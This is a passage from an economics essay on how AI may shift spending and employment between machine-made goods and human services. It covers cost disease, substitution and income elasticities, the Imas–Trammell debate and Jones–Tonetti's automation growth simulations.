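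Over the same period, intellectual property products grew from 4.3 to 12.7 percent of GDP, with most of the gain coming from the share of durable goods. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to changes in technology that made software and similar inputs more useful to firms relative to machines, and little of it to household tastes.

Services' share of GDP rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points every twenty years. For 2018 to 2038, Foerster and colleagues forecast a gain of 0.9 points if they extend the trends in the shares, and 1.2 points if they extend the causes in their model. In the model, there is about a two-in-three chance that the gain will be between 0.1 and 2.2 points. Productivity adds 0.7 points, trade and government 0.6, tastes 0.4 and labour supply 0.3, while changes in the inputs that firms use subtract 0.2. These contributions add up to more than the total gain. In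 the simpler forecast, household purchases alone would add 1.4 points, but changes in how much of its output each sector produces itself would subtract 0.7.

The slowdown is plausible because nondurable goods had shrunk to 9.2 percent of GDP by 2018, so there is much less spending left to shift from them to services. Duernecker and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting milder cost disease in the future.

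The forecast is a useful baseline for judging AI's effect because its data end before chatbots became widespread. A four-point gain by 2038 would suggest a break from the trend. But the forecast puts nurses, lawyers and estate agents in the same group, so it could be exactly right even if AI transformed spending within that group. If families replaced a lawyer with a software subscription, some of their money would move from services to intellectual property products, so the services share could fall even if spending on human care rose.

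### A chatbot and a therapist

None of the estimated elasticities measures substitution between services made cheaper by AI and trust-intensive ones. Duernecker and colleagues sort industries by past productivity growth. This puts legal services and computer systems design in the stagnant group with hospitals, while social assistance, which includes much care work, is in the progressive group. Their σ of 1.03 therefore measures substitution between two groups that each include some work AI can do and some that people want a person to do.

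A tenfold price change is also outside the range of the data. At the productivity growth rates in the data, stagnant services would take more than a century to become ten times as expensive relative to progressive ones. Households had decades to adjust to the price changes that did occur, so the data don't show whether a σ estimated from those changes would hold if the price of legal drafting or tutoring fell tenfold within a few years.

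Most importantly, broad groups of services mostly meet different needs. The progressive group includes pipelines, for example, which are no substitute for hospitals. A chatbot and a therapist both offer help to someone in distress, so σ between them is probably well above the σ between industries. If it were 2, a tenfold fall in the chatbot's relative price would cut the therapist's share of spending on the two from 50 to 9 percent. For tax preparation and home care, which hardly compete, σ could easily be below 1. The historical estimates are more informative about pairs like tax preparation and home care than about pairs like chatbots and therapists.

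A constant σ may not describe the choice between a person and a machine. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people refused AI altogether in about a third of answers on emotional support. Suppose 33 of a therapist's 100 clients would never use a chatbot, while the other 67 switch as soon as it costs a tenth as much. If a session with the therapist costs 1, spending on human therapy falls from 100 to 33, and spending on the chatbot is 6.7. The therapist loses two-thirds of the work but still receives 83 percent of total spending.

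That example shows why a human service's share of its own market is a poor guide to jobs. The switchers save 60.3, and how they spend it depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between emotional support and everything else. If they spend it on restaurant meals or a cleaner, most of the money still goes to human services, but not to therapists.

An adult learning Spanish could similarly replace a private tutor with a much cheaper AI one, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two may be high. But parents also rely on primary school teachers for supervision, and most don't pay them directly, so cheap AI lessons could improve teaching without giving families a reason to spend less on school. Estimates for the education industry combine both cases.

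### Replacing a human service or raising demand for it

A cheaper machine replaces a human service if it leads people to buy less of that service. But it can also lead them to buy more, simply because it saves them money, as in the example economy when σ is 0.5. Demand for the human service can also rise because the machine makes the person's work more useful or brings in customers who had never used the service before.

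The silent-film musicians described in the Economic Innovation Group's essay lost their jobs to recorded sound because audiences wanted music with the film, and most did not mind who or what supplied it.

Medicine is the best-documented case in which better technology was accompanied by more human work. New drugs, scanners and operations have given doctors more to do, since somebody has to choose the treatment, carry it out and watch for complications. According to Helland and Tabarrok, the number of American doctors per person and their real incomes have both risen steeply since 1960. In Sen's data, health care rose from 1.9 to 9.4 percent of consumption between 1947 and 2020. Income, insurance and an ageing population also raised demand, so technology explains only part of this growth. But it would be hard to explain why doctors became both more numerous and better paid if machines had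 mainly replaced them.

The delivery robots on Chinese campuses handled more than half of the deliveries, but that share alone is not enough to tell how much they replaced human couriers. Some customers may have used a robot for parcels they would otherwise have fetched themselves. The answer depends on how many parcels human couriers would have carried without the robots.

For therapy, the answer to the same question depends on people who talk to a chatbot but have never seen a therapist. Some of them may learn from it that they need more help and book an appointment. If one in ten did, it would take 670 new chatbot users to make up for the 67 clients who left the therapist in the earlier example, and if one in a hundred did, it would take 6,700.

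## Whether richer people spend more of their income on human service

Cheaper tax returns change a family's spending in two ways. The price effect is that care becomes more expensive relative to returns. The income effect is that the family is better off, because its old basket of services now costs less, and better-off families may divide their budgets differently. The share formula leaves out the income effect because it assumes that rich and poor households facing the same prices split their budgets in the same proportions.

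Suppose a family spends 10 percent of its income on care, and its income rises by 10 percent while prices stay the same. If its income elasticity for care is 1.5, it spends about 15 percent more on care, and care's share of its income rises to about 10.5 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, it spends about 5 percent more on care, and the share falls to about 9.5 percent. Rising incomes therefore increase the share spent on human services only if their income elasticity is above 1. Economists call demand "nonhomothetic" when spending shares change with income.

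Unlike the price effect, the income effect can occur even when productivity grows equally across services. If AI made carers and tax preparers more productive by the same factor, the relative price of care would not change and there would be no cost disease, but care could still take a larger share of spending as people got richer.

### Income effects in 39 countries

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, estimate how much each effect contributed to the movement of workers from farms to factories and then to services. Their demand system adds one term to the share formula. For any two sectors i and j,

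log(spendingᵢ / spendingⱼ) = (1 − σ) log(pᵢ / pⱼ) + (1 − σ)(εᵢ − εⱼ) log C + constant

The price term is the old formula in logarithms. In the new term, C is households' real consumption, and each sector has its own parameter ε. When σ is below 1, households spend a larger share of their budget on the sector with the larger ε as they get richer.

Suppose that in the example economy σ is 0.5, and ε is 1.5 for care and 0.5 for tax returns. Before AI arrives, the income elasticities are 1.25 for care and 0.75 for returns. When AI makes tax preparers ten times as productive, care's share of spending rises from 50 to 81 percent. The price effect alone would raise it to 76 percent.

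Many older demand systems give households a fixed minimum need for food. That minimum matters less as income grows, so income effects fade in rich countries by assumption. In this demand system they never fade, which matters for forecasts about people much richer than today's. Comin and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating ε separately for American households above and below the median income, and found no significant difference. Estimates for Indian households were also similar, although food takes 52 percent of their spending and only 12 percent of Americans'.

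In their 2020 manuscript, Comin and colleagues mainly use data from 39 countries, including Ghana, Taiwan and the United States, covering an average of 42 years each since 1947. They report average income elasticities of 0.56 for agriculture, 1.03 for manufacturing and 1.14 for services. Doubling income at fixed prices would raise spending on services relative to manufactured goods by only about 8 percent. Among American households, the elasticities are 1.20 for services and 0.83 for manufactured goods, so the same doubling would raise relative spending on services by about 29 percent.

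These effects are modest for each percent of extra income, but incomes grew a great deal. Income effects alone explain 98 percent of the shift in employment between agriculture and manufacturing that the model predicts within countries, and price effects alone explain 2 percent. For the shift between services and manufacturing, the shares are 84 percent and 27 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because incomes and relative prices moved together, so the two effects overlap. Even counting the whole overlap as a price effect, income explains 73 percent.

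The claim that income effects account for about three-quarters of structural change comes from a paper by Comin and colleagues, but the figure has varied. They put it at over 75 percent in a 2019 revision of their working paper, the number Imas quotes. Lashkari's web page gives over 80 percent, and the abstract in Econometrica gives only "the bulk". These are all shares of the change the model predicts, not of the change that happened. For services relative to manufacturing, the predictions vary only 57 percent as much as the actual employment ratios, and part of that variation comes from permanent differences between countries.

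Comin and colleagues find larger price effects among the mostly rich OECD countries, at 13 percent for agriculture and 36 percent for services. They think this may partly reflect better price statistics. The economist Timo Boppart, using postwar American data, found that income and prices mattered about equally. Comin and colleagues attribute some of the difference to his demand system, in which buyers respond less to prices as the economy grows. Their own estimates would be biased if tastes changed at the same time as incomes or prices, but they consider this unlikely because the results are similar in rich and poor countries.

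The greater difficulty for AI is that "services" in the household data includes rent, utilities and television subscriptions. When Comin and colleagues separated housing from other services, spending on housing responded to income at least as strongly, and rent pays for very little human attention. In a version of their analysis with more sectors, finance, insurance and real estate responded most to income. Community, social and personal services responded only slightly more than manufacturing across all countries, and less than manufacturing in the OECD. That version leaves out government services for lack of data, so it may miss much of schooling and health care. It still gives little support to the idea that rising incomes have mainly favoured personal service.

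### Where the money ends up

A more direct approach is to measure how much of a household's spending eventually becomes workers' pay. *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) does this for the United States. According to a 2018 version of the article, Hubmer used accounts for about four hundred industries to calculate what fraction of the price of each good or service goes to workers along its whole supply chain, then matched the results to surveys of household spending from 1980 to 2015. Throughout the period, richer households spent a larger fraction of their money on labour-intensive goods and services.

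If people's spending changes in the same way when they get richer, economic growth should raise the labour share, the fraction of national income that workers receive. But the American labour share was roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell. Hubmer's explanation is that equipment was also getting cheaper, with its price falling relative to consumer prices by about 3 percent a year before 1982 and about 6 percent a year afterwards. He estimates that firms substitute equipment for workers so readily that cheaper equipment raises capital's share of costs. This offset the effect of rising incomes before the early 1980s and outweighed it afterwards.

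Most economists had estimated weaker substitution, so the explanation depends on a contested number. Hubmer defends it by showing that the labour share fell most in goods whose production relied heavily on equipment, and that rising profit margins do not account for the pattern. The comparison between households is less reliable for forecasting, because rich and poor families also differ in age, education and where they live, and getting richer does not change all of these.

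### Imas's case for the relational sector

Imas assumes that AI will make commodities cheap, defining commodities as products whose value does not depend on who made them. Cheaper commodities raise real income, at least for people who keep their incomes. He relies on Comin and colleagues for the premise that richer societies shift their spending toward goods and services with a high income elasticity.

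The argument also depends on human-provided services having a high income elasticity that stays high. Imas points out that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. A ratio of 6 for a category, for example, would imply an elasticity of about 1.2. But spending in these categories also covers food, buildings and screens, and a rich family that pays school fees may be paying for a teacher whom taxpayers would otherwise have paid.

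Imas expects the income elasticity of demand for human service to stay high because people want some things because others want them and cannot have them, which the French thinker René Girard called mimetic desire. An Armani suit, for example, appeals partly because many people who want one cannot have one. Unlike the need for shirts, the desire to be ahead of the neighbours is never satisfied for good, because the neighbours are getting richer too. Imas's main evidence that such a desire exists, and that human work satisfies it better than AI's work does, comes from his exclusivity experiments.

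If all this holds, spending and jobs will move to the relational sector. The cost disease would reinforce the shift by making human services more expensive. For Imas this is "a feature, not a bug", because it keeps people employed. He also thinks it makes a collapse in demand less likely, because people who tire of buying more machine-made goods can still spend their money on human services.

Exclusivity supports only part of this argument. It explains why someone would pay for a bespoke suit or a table at a famous restaurant, but a frail man does not value his carer more because his neighbour has none. Imas includes teachers, nurses and therapists because their warmth, judgment and attention are part of what people buy. That is plausible, but the desire for attention may well have a limit. Most people would probably like a more attentive doctor, but few would want ten times as many appointments.

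Imas claims that human service will remain a substantial part of the economy and that workers will move into it, though he accepts that the labour share may shrink. He limits the argument to rich countries. Poorer countries that depend on commodity exports could lose their customers before they have the income to support a large relational sector.

### How a mild taste for people could dominate spending

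Trammell had published his Forethought essay in March 2026, and Imas responds to it at the end of his own. Trammell doubts that human service will keep the labour share high, but he first shows how it could, even if people care about it very little. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human service. Machines alone can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human service can never add more than 1.

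When each person has K units of machine-made goods and L units of human service, one more unit of machine-made goods is worth 10e^(−K) and one more unit of human service is worth e^(−L). Prices are proportional to these values, so the ratio of spending on human service to spending on machine-made goods is Le^(−L) divided by 10Ke^(−K). If the number of people does not grow, and there is always one unit of human service per person, human service takes 9 percent of spending when each person has one unit of machine-made goods, 52 percent with five units, and 99 percent with ten. The share rises because the value of one more unit of machine-made goods falls faster than their quantity grows.

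Human service is also a luxury in this example. When there are five units of machine-made goods per person and the average budget is 1, someone with a budget below 0.38 buys no human service, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on it. Trammell thinks standard economic models give too little weight to this possibility because they combine everything people consume and invest into a single "output", or assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions.

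### Trammell's reasons for doubt

Natural beaches, historical artefacts, flight paths for private jets and patented products also stay scarce, and they compete with human service for the same money. In the United States, mining makes up 1.2 percent of GDP and arts, entertainment and recreation 1.1 percent, with wages in the latter sector amounting to less than 0.6 percent, so human performance does not clearly start with a larger share of the economy than natural resources. Some machine-made goods and services, such as weapons, advertising and legal services, may also keep their value however plentiful they become, because buyers want more of them than their rivals have. If both sides in a lawsuit double their spending on AI lawyers, neither gains an advantage, but either would be at a disadvantage if it cut back alone.

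Trammell also puts the cost of the buyer's time into a formula, in which L is the fraction of time that a person spends with human performers, and satisfaction is

(1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Here N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. An hour with the performers is worth 1, and the same hour spent otherwise is worth N(1 − e^(−K)), so performers lose their audience once that value exceeds 1. Trammell applies the same reasoning to other things people have in limited supply, such as appetite and space at home, since someone who eats a human-cooked dinner eats it instead of another dinner.

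He puts most weight on the invention of new goods. The result that human service takes over spending depends on the assumption that satisfaction from machine-made goods can't exceed 10 units. If new products raise that ceiling to N, K units of machine-made goods give satisfaction of N(1 − e^(−K/N)). With a ceiling of 10, ten units of machine-made goods and one unit of human service, human service takes 9 percent of spending. If the quantity of machine-made goods then grows tenfold, that share rises to 99 percent without new inventions, but falls to 1 percent if inventions also raise the ceiling tenfold.

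Trammell illustrates this with Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace, and singers' share of spending stayed close to zero. Trammell thinks Hubmer's result reflects the same process. Hubmer's model has a fixed list of 362 goods, but each is a changing collection of products, and new products have on average relied more on machines.

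The argument from invention is strong, but it depends on inventors continuing to raise the value of machine-made goods and not of human service. Inventions have also made some human work more valuable, as new treatments have done for doctors. Trammell answers that once robots can do everything people can, new technology should improve machine-provided experiences at least as much as human ones. He grants that some human advantages may last, since people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers. He concludes that the taste for human service will probably slow the long-run fall in the labour share without reversing it. He does not predict that wages will fall, because a small share of a very large income can still be a high wage.

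### Medieval lords and modern billionaires

In the comments under Imas's essay, Trammell argued against inferring how everyone will spend in the future from how the rich spend today. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people have become hundreds of times richer since then, yet they still spend almost nothing on performers. Comparing rich and poor people at one moment leaves out everything people will invent before the poor become rich. In Trammell's example, nobody could predict the budget of an American with $40,000 in 2026 by studying someone in medieval England with forty times the average income.

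Imas replied that medieval lords couldn't choose between a craftsman's work and a cheap automated substitute, while today's rich can and still buy handmade clothes and meals a chef prepares for them. He also rejected performers as a measure of human service, because his relational sector is much broader.

His point about choice weakens the medieval comparison but does not answer the objection. Today's billionaires have cheap machine-made clothes, but no machine can yet care for their children or argue with them over dinner. Their spending shows only what people prefer to the machines of 2026, and their preferences may differ once better machines are invented.

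Imas admitted that he had overstated the difference between the questions the two essays ask, and that the real disagreement is whether new products will outweigh the shift towards human service. Trammell accepted that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly human service, spending on human service may have risen a lot over time and could keep rising. In a later conversation, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell said of his central prediction that "it could go either way". Imas agreed that if enough new machine-made products keep appearing, and nothing similar happens in human service, the labour share will go to zero.

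### Is a doctor's visit a human service?

The disagreement therefore depends on whether care and teaching count as human service. If Trammell is right that people do this work mainly because machines cannot yet, history gives little reason for optimism, since the human services that have grown so much are ones that machines will eventually provide. If care and teaching do count, as Imas believes, human service has been growing for a century, even as many new products appeared.

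Imas told Patel that a doctor's job includes filling in insurance forms, calling pharmaceutical companies and talking to patients. AI might take over everything except giving the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients would pay more for a person to do these, he counts the job as relational, and he expects the human part to become the main thing people pay for.

But Imas could be right about what patients want and still be wrong about how many people they will employ. Suppose a visit costs 100 dollars, all of it for the doctor's work, and 20 dollars of that pays for the conversation. If AI then does the rest for 5 dollars, a visit costs 25. Even if every patient still insists on a human doctor, doctors' total pay falls by 80 percent unless patients buy more conversation. If they buy twice as much, it falls by 60 percent, and they would have to buy five times as much to restore it.

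Past spending data cannot show whether richer people spend more of their income on human service, because until recently a patient could not buy a diagnosis without buying a doctor's time. Imas proposes offering people the same service in several versions, one fully automated and others in which a person does a single task, and measuring how much more they would pay for each version that involves a person. He says economists do not have these data. The computer games experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann came close for one product and found no premium for human work, but the result may not apply to services where people want comfort from the provider.

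In his conversation with Patel, Trammell also regards legal requirements that keep some services human, such as licences and the insistence on human judges and jurors, as transitional. He expects societies that let AI take over these roles to outcompete the others once AI does them much better. If he is right, even the legally protected part of trust-intensive work would not guarantee a lasting minimum of human employment.

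### If a few people own the machines

Several readers of Imas's essay objected that the gains from AI may go to a small number of owners, who cannot possibly want enough human service to employ everyone else. A simple case shows how much depends on the owners. Suppose machines make everything except human service, so that all wages come from it. Workers spend 30 percent of their income on human service, and owners spend a fraction a of theirs. If w is the share of national income that goes to wages, then

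w = a(1 − w) + 0.3w, so w = a / (0.7 + a)

If workers and the owners of machines both spend 30 percent of their income on human service, wages are 30 percent of national income. If the owners spend only 5 percent, wages are less than 7 percent. Workers can hire each other, but each time they spend their wages, 70 percent goes to the owners, and workers get that money back only if the owners hire people.

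Patel suspects that owners would spend only a small fraction of their income on human service. He noted that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, where it pays for data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating wealth save the most, so they will eventually own most of it. Some of them may compete for status by owning rockets or sports teams instead of employing staff.

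Imas answered that wealthy industrialists historically ended up spending their fortunes, for example on libraries, because they wanted other people's admiration. He thinks the rich would consume more and save less if machines became so plentiful that investing in more of them earned little. But he said he had "nothing to say" about the possibility that wealth becomes so concentrated that a few unusual people determine the outcome.

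Past inequality has been better for service workers than this suggests. Hubmer found that rising inequality slightly strengthened the income effect, though by less than a tenth as much as the rise in average income. According to the working paper *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization*, sectors that gain from rising incomes employ many high-skilled and low-skilled workers, so both average income growth and inequality raised demand for these groups between 1980 and 2016, with inequality accounting for about a quarter of the effect. But both findings come from economies in which most households lived mainly on wages.

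The number of owners matters as well as their wealth. If each rich household employed 50 people, it would take about a million such households, fewer than one in a hundred in America, to employ the nearly 50 million Americans in Imas's relational occupations. But at $50,000 a worker, each household would have to spend $2.5 million a year on staff and have enough work for 50 people.

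## Services that are part machine and part human, and the limit they set on growth

Most services are bundles of tasks, and AI may take over some of them while a person keeps the rest, as when a therapist hands her paperwork to software. The service's cost falls as the machine part gets cheaper, but later it tends to rise again because most of the remaining cost is human time.

### How the human part takes over the bill

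Suppose a visit to a doctor costs 100, of which 60 pays for her time with the patient and 40 for her time on paperwork. AI then does the paperwork for 4, so the visit costs 64. After that, wages grow 2 percent a year faster than prices in general, while the price of the software stays the same. The cost of the visit rises by 1.9 percent in the first year, almost as fast as wages, because the doctor's time now makes up 94 percent of it. After about 24 years her time costs 96, and the visit costs 100 again.

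AI still saves money, because without it the visit would by then cost 160. But even if the software had been free from the start, the cost would have taken only about two years longer to return to 100.

These figures also depend on the doctor using the time she saves to see more patients, nearly seventeen a day instead of ten. If she instead gave the same ten patients longer visits, each would get two-thirds more of her attention, but a visit would cost 104, because her working day costs as much as before and the software comes on top. Statistics that count visits would then show a small fall in productivity. A visit would also cost 104 if she went home early on the same pay. The minutes a tool saves are therefore a poor guide to whether care gets cheaper.

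The doctor's software improved once. In other bundles the machine part keeps improving for decades. Baumol, Blackman and Wolff (1985), in *Unbalanced Growth Revisited*, called such activities "asymptotically stagnant", meaning that they start out progressive and behave more and more like a string quartet. If a unit of the service needs the two parts in fixed proportions, its cost in year t is

h(1 + g)ᵗ + m(1 − d)ᵗ

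where h and m are the starting costs of the human and machine parts, g is the growth of wages and d is the yearly fall in the price of the machine part. At first the falling term is large and the total drops. Later there is almost nothing left of it to fall, and the total grows at nearly the rate g.

Television is one example. An hour of new drama needs actors, who rehearse and perform much as they would on a stage, and electronic transmission, which gets steadily cheaper. Baumol (2006), in *The Arts in the “New Economy”*, argues that the mass media therefore suffer from the cost disease too, because the handicraft parts come to dominate their budgets.

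Among services that combine machine and human work, computing has the best figures. In *Information Technology and the Service Sector*, Baumol reports that some estimates put the handicraft share of computing budgets, mostly software production, at perhaps 20 percent at the start of the 1970s and about 80 percent at the end. These figures are rough, but if hardware and labor were used in fixed proportions, they imply that hardware became sixteen times cheaper relative to labor.

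Suppose wages rose 2 percent a year faster than other prices. Hardware prices must then have fallen by about 23 percent a year, and a unit of computing that cost 100 at the start of the decade cost about 30 at the end. If both trends had continued, the cost would have reached a low of just under 29 in the fourteenth year. By the thirtieth year it would have risen above 36, although hardware would have been practically free by then.

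Baumol concluded that much of the information industry could suffer from the cost disease, assuming that its human part, largely programming, would stay human. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes AI in software engineering as something close to a digital worker. If that is right, the stagnant part of computing has become progressive, and its cost can start falling again. The same could happen to the doctor's visit if patients came to accept a diagnosis from a machine, but not to a service whose customers are paying for the human part that remains.

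The assumption that machine and human work are combined in fixed proportions also matters. If scans and tests became very cheap, a doctor might order many more of them for each hour she spends with patients, and her patients might get better results from that hour. The cost per visit would then rise as Baumol predicted, while the cost per recovery kept falling.

### Slow services that firms buy from each other

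Some slow-growing services are sold mainly to other firms, and these need not slow the whole economy. Oulton (1999), in *Must the growth rate decline?*, compares two imaginary economies that make cars. Everybody outside the car industry cuts hair in the first economy, while in the second they provide business services, such as accounting, that only car makers buy.

Suppose an economy has only two industries, and productivity grows by 2 percent a year in car making and by 0.5 percent in hairdressing. Overall productivity growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of workers. If hairdressers' share of workers rises from 20 to 40 percent, overall growth falls from 1.7 to 1.4 percent, as Baumol predicted.

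In the economy with accountants, households buy only cars. Car output grows by 2 percent a year because the car plants make better use of everything they buy. Each accountant also gets through 0.5 percent more work a year, which adds to growth 0.5 percent times the share of people who are accountants. If that share rises from 20 to 40 percent, growth rises from 2.1 to 2.2 percent, even though workers have moved into the slower industry.

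As accountants become more productive, their services get cheaper relative to wages, so car makers buy more accounting for each worker they employ directly. But each accountant also does more, so workers move into accounting only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, between accounting and direct labour in the car plants is above 1. If it is below 1, the share of accountants shrinks and growth falls back towards 2 percent.

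Oulton applied the idea to Britain, where total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 0.94 percent a year between 1973 and 1995. Financial and business services improved more slowly than manufacturing but sold much of their output to other firms, and their importance grew. Oulton calculated that this shift raised the national growth rate by only 0.08 percentage points a year, but by Baumol's reasoning it should have lowered growth.

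One objection is that firms were simply relabelling work, as when a factory dismissed its cleaners and hired a cleaning company that employed the same people. Oulton replies that relabelling alone should move jobs in both directions, but for decades they moved towards services. He thinks the outside companies organised the work better or paid less for it.

The result also holds only if productivity in the slow industry is rising. Oulton notes that in one American dataset, TFP in finance, insurance and property fell between 1977 and 1991, so moving workers into that sector would have reduced growth. In Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez's forecast for Europe, output per worker in business services falls by 0.4 percent a year. If TFP also fell, applying Oulton's argument would lower the growth forecast. Hartwig and Krämer (2019) accept his logic but consider its relevance an empirical question.

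AI could strengthen the favourable case, because firms buy a great deal of drafting, bookkeeping and programming from one another. If productivity in the accounting industry grew by 5 percent a year instead of 0.5, the car economy with 20 percent accountants would grow by 3 percent a year instead of 2.1. Trust-intensive services would benefit too. A care agency that spends a tenth of its budget on billing and scheduling could cut its fees by up to a tenth if AI made both nearly free. After that, its fees would go almost entirely to wages, as the doctor's do.

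### Why income in the example economy has a ceiling

The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy, since a household's budget is also a bundle. In the example economy, with σ at 0.5, the formula for household satisfaction simplifies to

C × R / (C + R)

where C is units of care and R is tax returns. Before AI there are 50 of each, and satisfaction is 25. Doubling both quantities would double it, so the measure can stand for real income.

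The fraction R/(C + R) is always below 1, however many tax returns are done, so satisfaction can never exceed C. C can never exceed 100, because the economy has 100 workers and each carer provides one unit of care. Real income can therefore rise at most fourfold, from 25 to 100, even if AI does an unlimited number of tax returns for free.

The fourfold limit is the product of two doublings. If the fifty carers keep working as before and tax returns become unlimited, satisfaction doubles from 25 to 50. If the fifty tax preparers, who now have nothing to do, all become carers, it doubles again to 100. If they cannot retrain, the economy gets only the first doubling.

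With σ at 1.5, satisfaction is (C^(1/3) + R^(1/3))³, which is always larger than R. Enough returns can therefore make up for any shortage of care, and satisfaction has no ceiling. With σ at exactly 1, satisfaction can also grow without limit as long as somebody provides some care. The table shows how many times larger real income becomes when workers can change jobs freely.

| Output per tax preparer | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
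|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times higher | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times higher | 3.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times higher | 3.8 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 4 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

When σ is 0.5, the first tenfold improvement more than doubles income, while the third raises it by less than a sixth. After the third, 97 of the 100 workers are carers, so making the other three more productive adds little to income.

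If care starts with a share s of spending and σ is below 1, the ceiling is (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)) times the starting income. When σ is 0, households consume in fixed proportions and the ceiling in the example is twofold, which is the case Baumol described in his fourth proposition. When σ is 0.8, the ceiling is 32-fold. The starting share matters just as much. If care started at only 5 percent of spending, the ceiling at a σ of 0.5 would be 400-fold, too high to affect anyone alive today.

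A ceiling therefore exists only if σ is below 1, and it is close only if human services already take up much of the budget. Duernecker and colleagues estimate a σ of 1.03 between stagnant and progressive services, but their groups mix work that AI can do with work that it cannot, so the σ that matters for AI could still be below 1.

### Weak links in production

Economists who study AI and growth usually place the limit on growth inside production, in weak links. These are essential tasks that machines have not taken over and that therefore limit total output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) applied this idea to AI and emphasised that such bottlenecks may hold back growth even when automation goes a long way. They also noted that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

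Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since tried to quantify the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They model output as a combination of many tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is only 0.3, so more of one task is a poor substitute for another. If every task but one became unlimited, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

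They support the low σ with published estimates of substitution between capital and labour, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, which in their model are upper limits for σ between tasks. They also note that payments for computing rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of American business income in the late 1990s but have since fallen to 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. A falling share is what we would expect when something gets much cheaper and σ is below 1. A low σ between tasks is compatible with a σ above 1 between groups of services in household budgets, because a family can spend less on restaurants and more on broadcasting even though a hospital cannot replace its nurses with billing software.

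With these assumptions, very good AI in a narrow field adds surprisingly little to GDP. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI did everything that software does now with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less with σ at 0.3. If AI took over all cognitive work that people could do remotely, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, they find that GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

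That calculation holds everyone else's output constant. In the example economy, half the gain came from displaced workers moving into the remaining human tasks. If displaced office workers did the same here and doubled the labour available for manual and personal work, with machines elsewhere unchanged, the gain would be nearly half of GDP instead of less than a fifth. The size of the bottleneck depends heavily on whether a former analyst can be as useful as an experienced nurse or electrician.

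To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge how much of each task machines did in each decade. By this estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people were still doing.

Combining these figures with official productivity data, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine's cost falls to that of a person, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no more tasks, total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would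 have been at least 87 percent lower.

The weakest part of the evidence is ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If that estimate is twice the true rate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster. Changing σ matters less, since the loss from freezing automation is still at least 57 percent when σ is 0.1.

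### Two simulations of the next decades

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate the future. In their model, ideas make machines more productive, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research, which is itself partly automated. Baumol had described a gloomier loop in his essay on information technology. Research raises productivity elsewhere, which makes labour-intensive research relatively more expensive and so discourages firms from using it. He worried that the process might even bring itself to an end. The two loops differ in whether machines can take over the human part of research.

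In one simulation, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate typical of private business since 1950. Annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other simulation, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Annual growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must still do some essential tasks.

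Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but it still shows how the last human tasks limit growth. Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with 3 percent of tasks permanently reserved for people, with a human share that shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and with full automation. If 3 percent of tasks stay human, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5 percent a year, which is how fast people get better at their work. The share of income going to owners of machines falls towards zero, because everything machines make is nearly free. Tasks that might stay human include rewiring an old building and trust-intensive services such as teaching a kindergarten class or caring for a confused dementia patient overnight.

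In the slower simulation, the three versions are indistinguishable for 75 years. So whether some work stays human forever matters very little for growth this century if automation continues at its old pace, but a great deal if it speeds up.

How fast the loop runs depends on a single number, which is approximately

(0.5 + x/(1 − σ)) / 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly improvement of people at their tasks, in percent, and 3 is the current growth of total output, in percent. As the human share shrinks towards zero, growth explodes if the formula's value is above 1 and settles at a finite rate if it is below. With σ at 0.3, the value is just under 1 when x is 1.7 and about 2 when x is 4, as in the computer industry. The value also depends on σ. At a σ of 0.5, still within the range of published estimates for capital and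 labour, the old pace of automation (an x of 1.7) would give 1.3. The mild result of the slower simulation is therefore close to the threshold for explosive growth.

### Why the drag may be small for now

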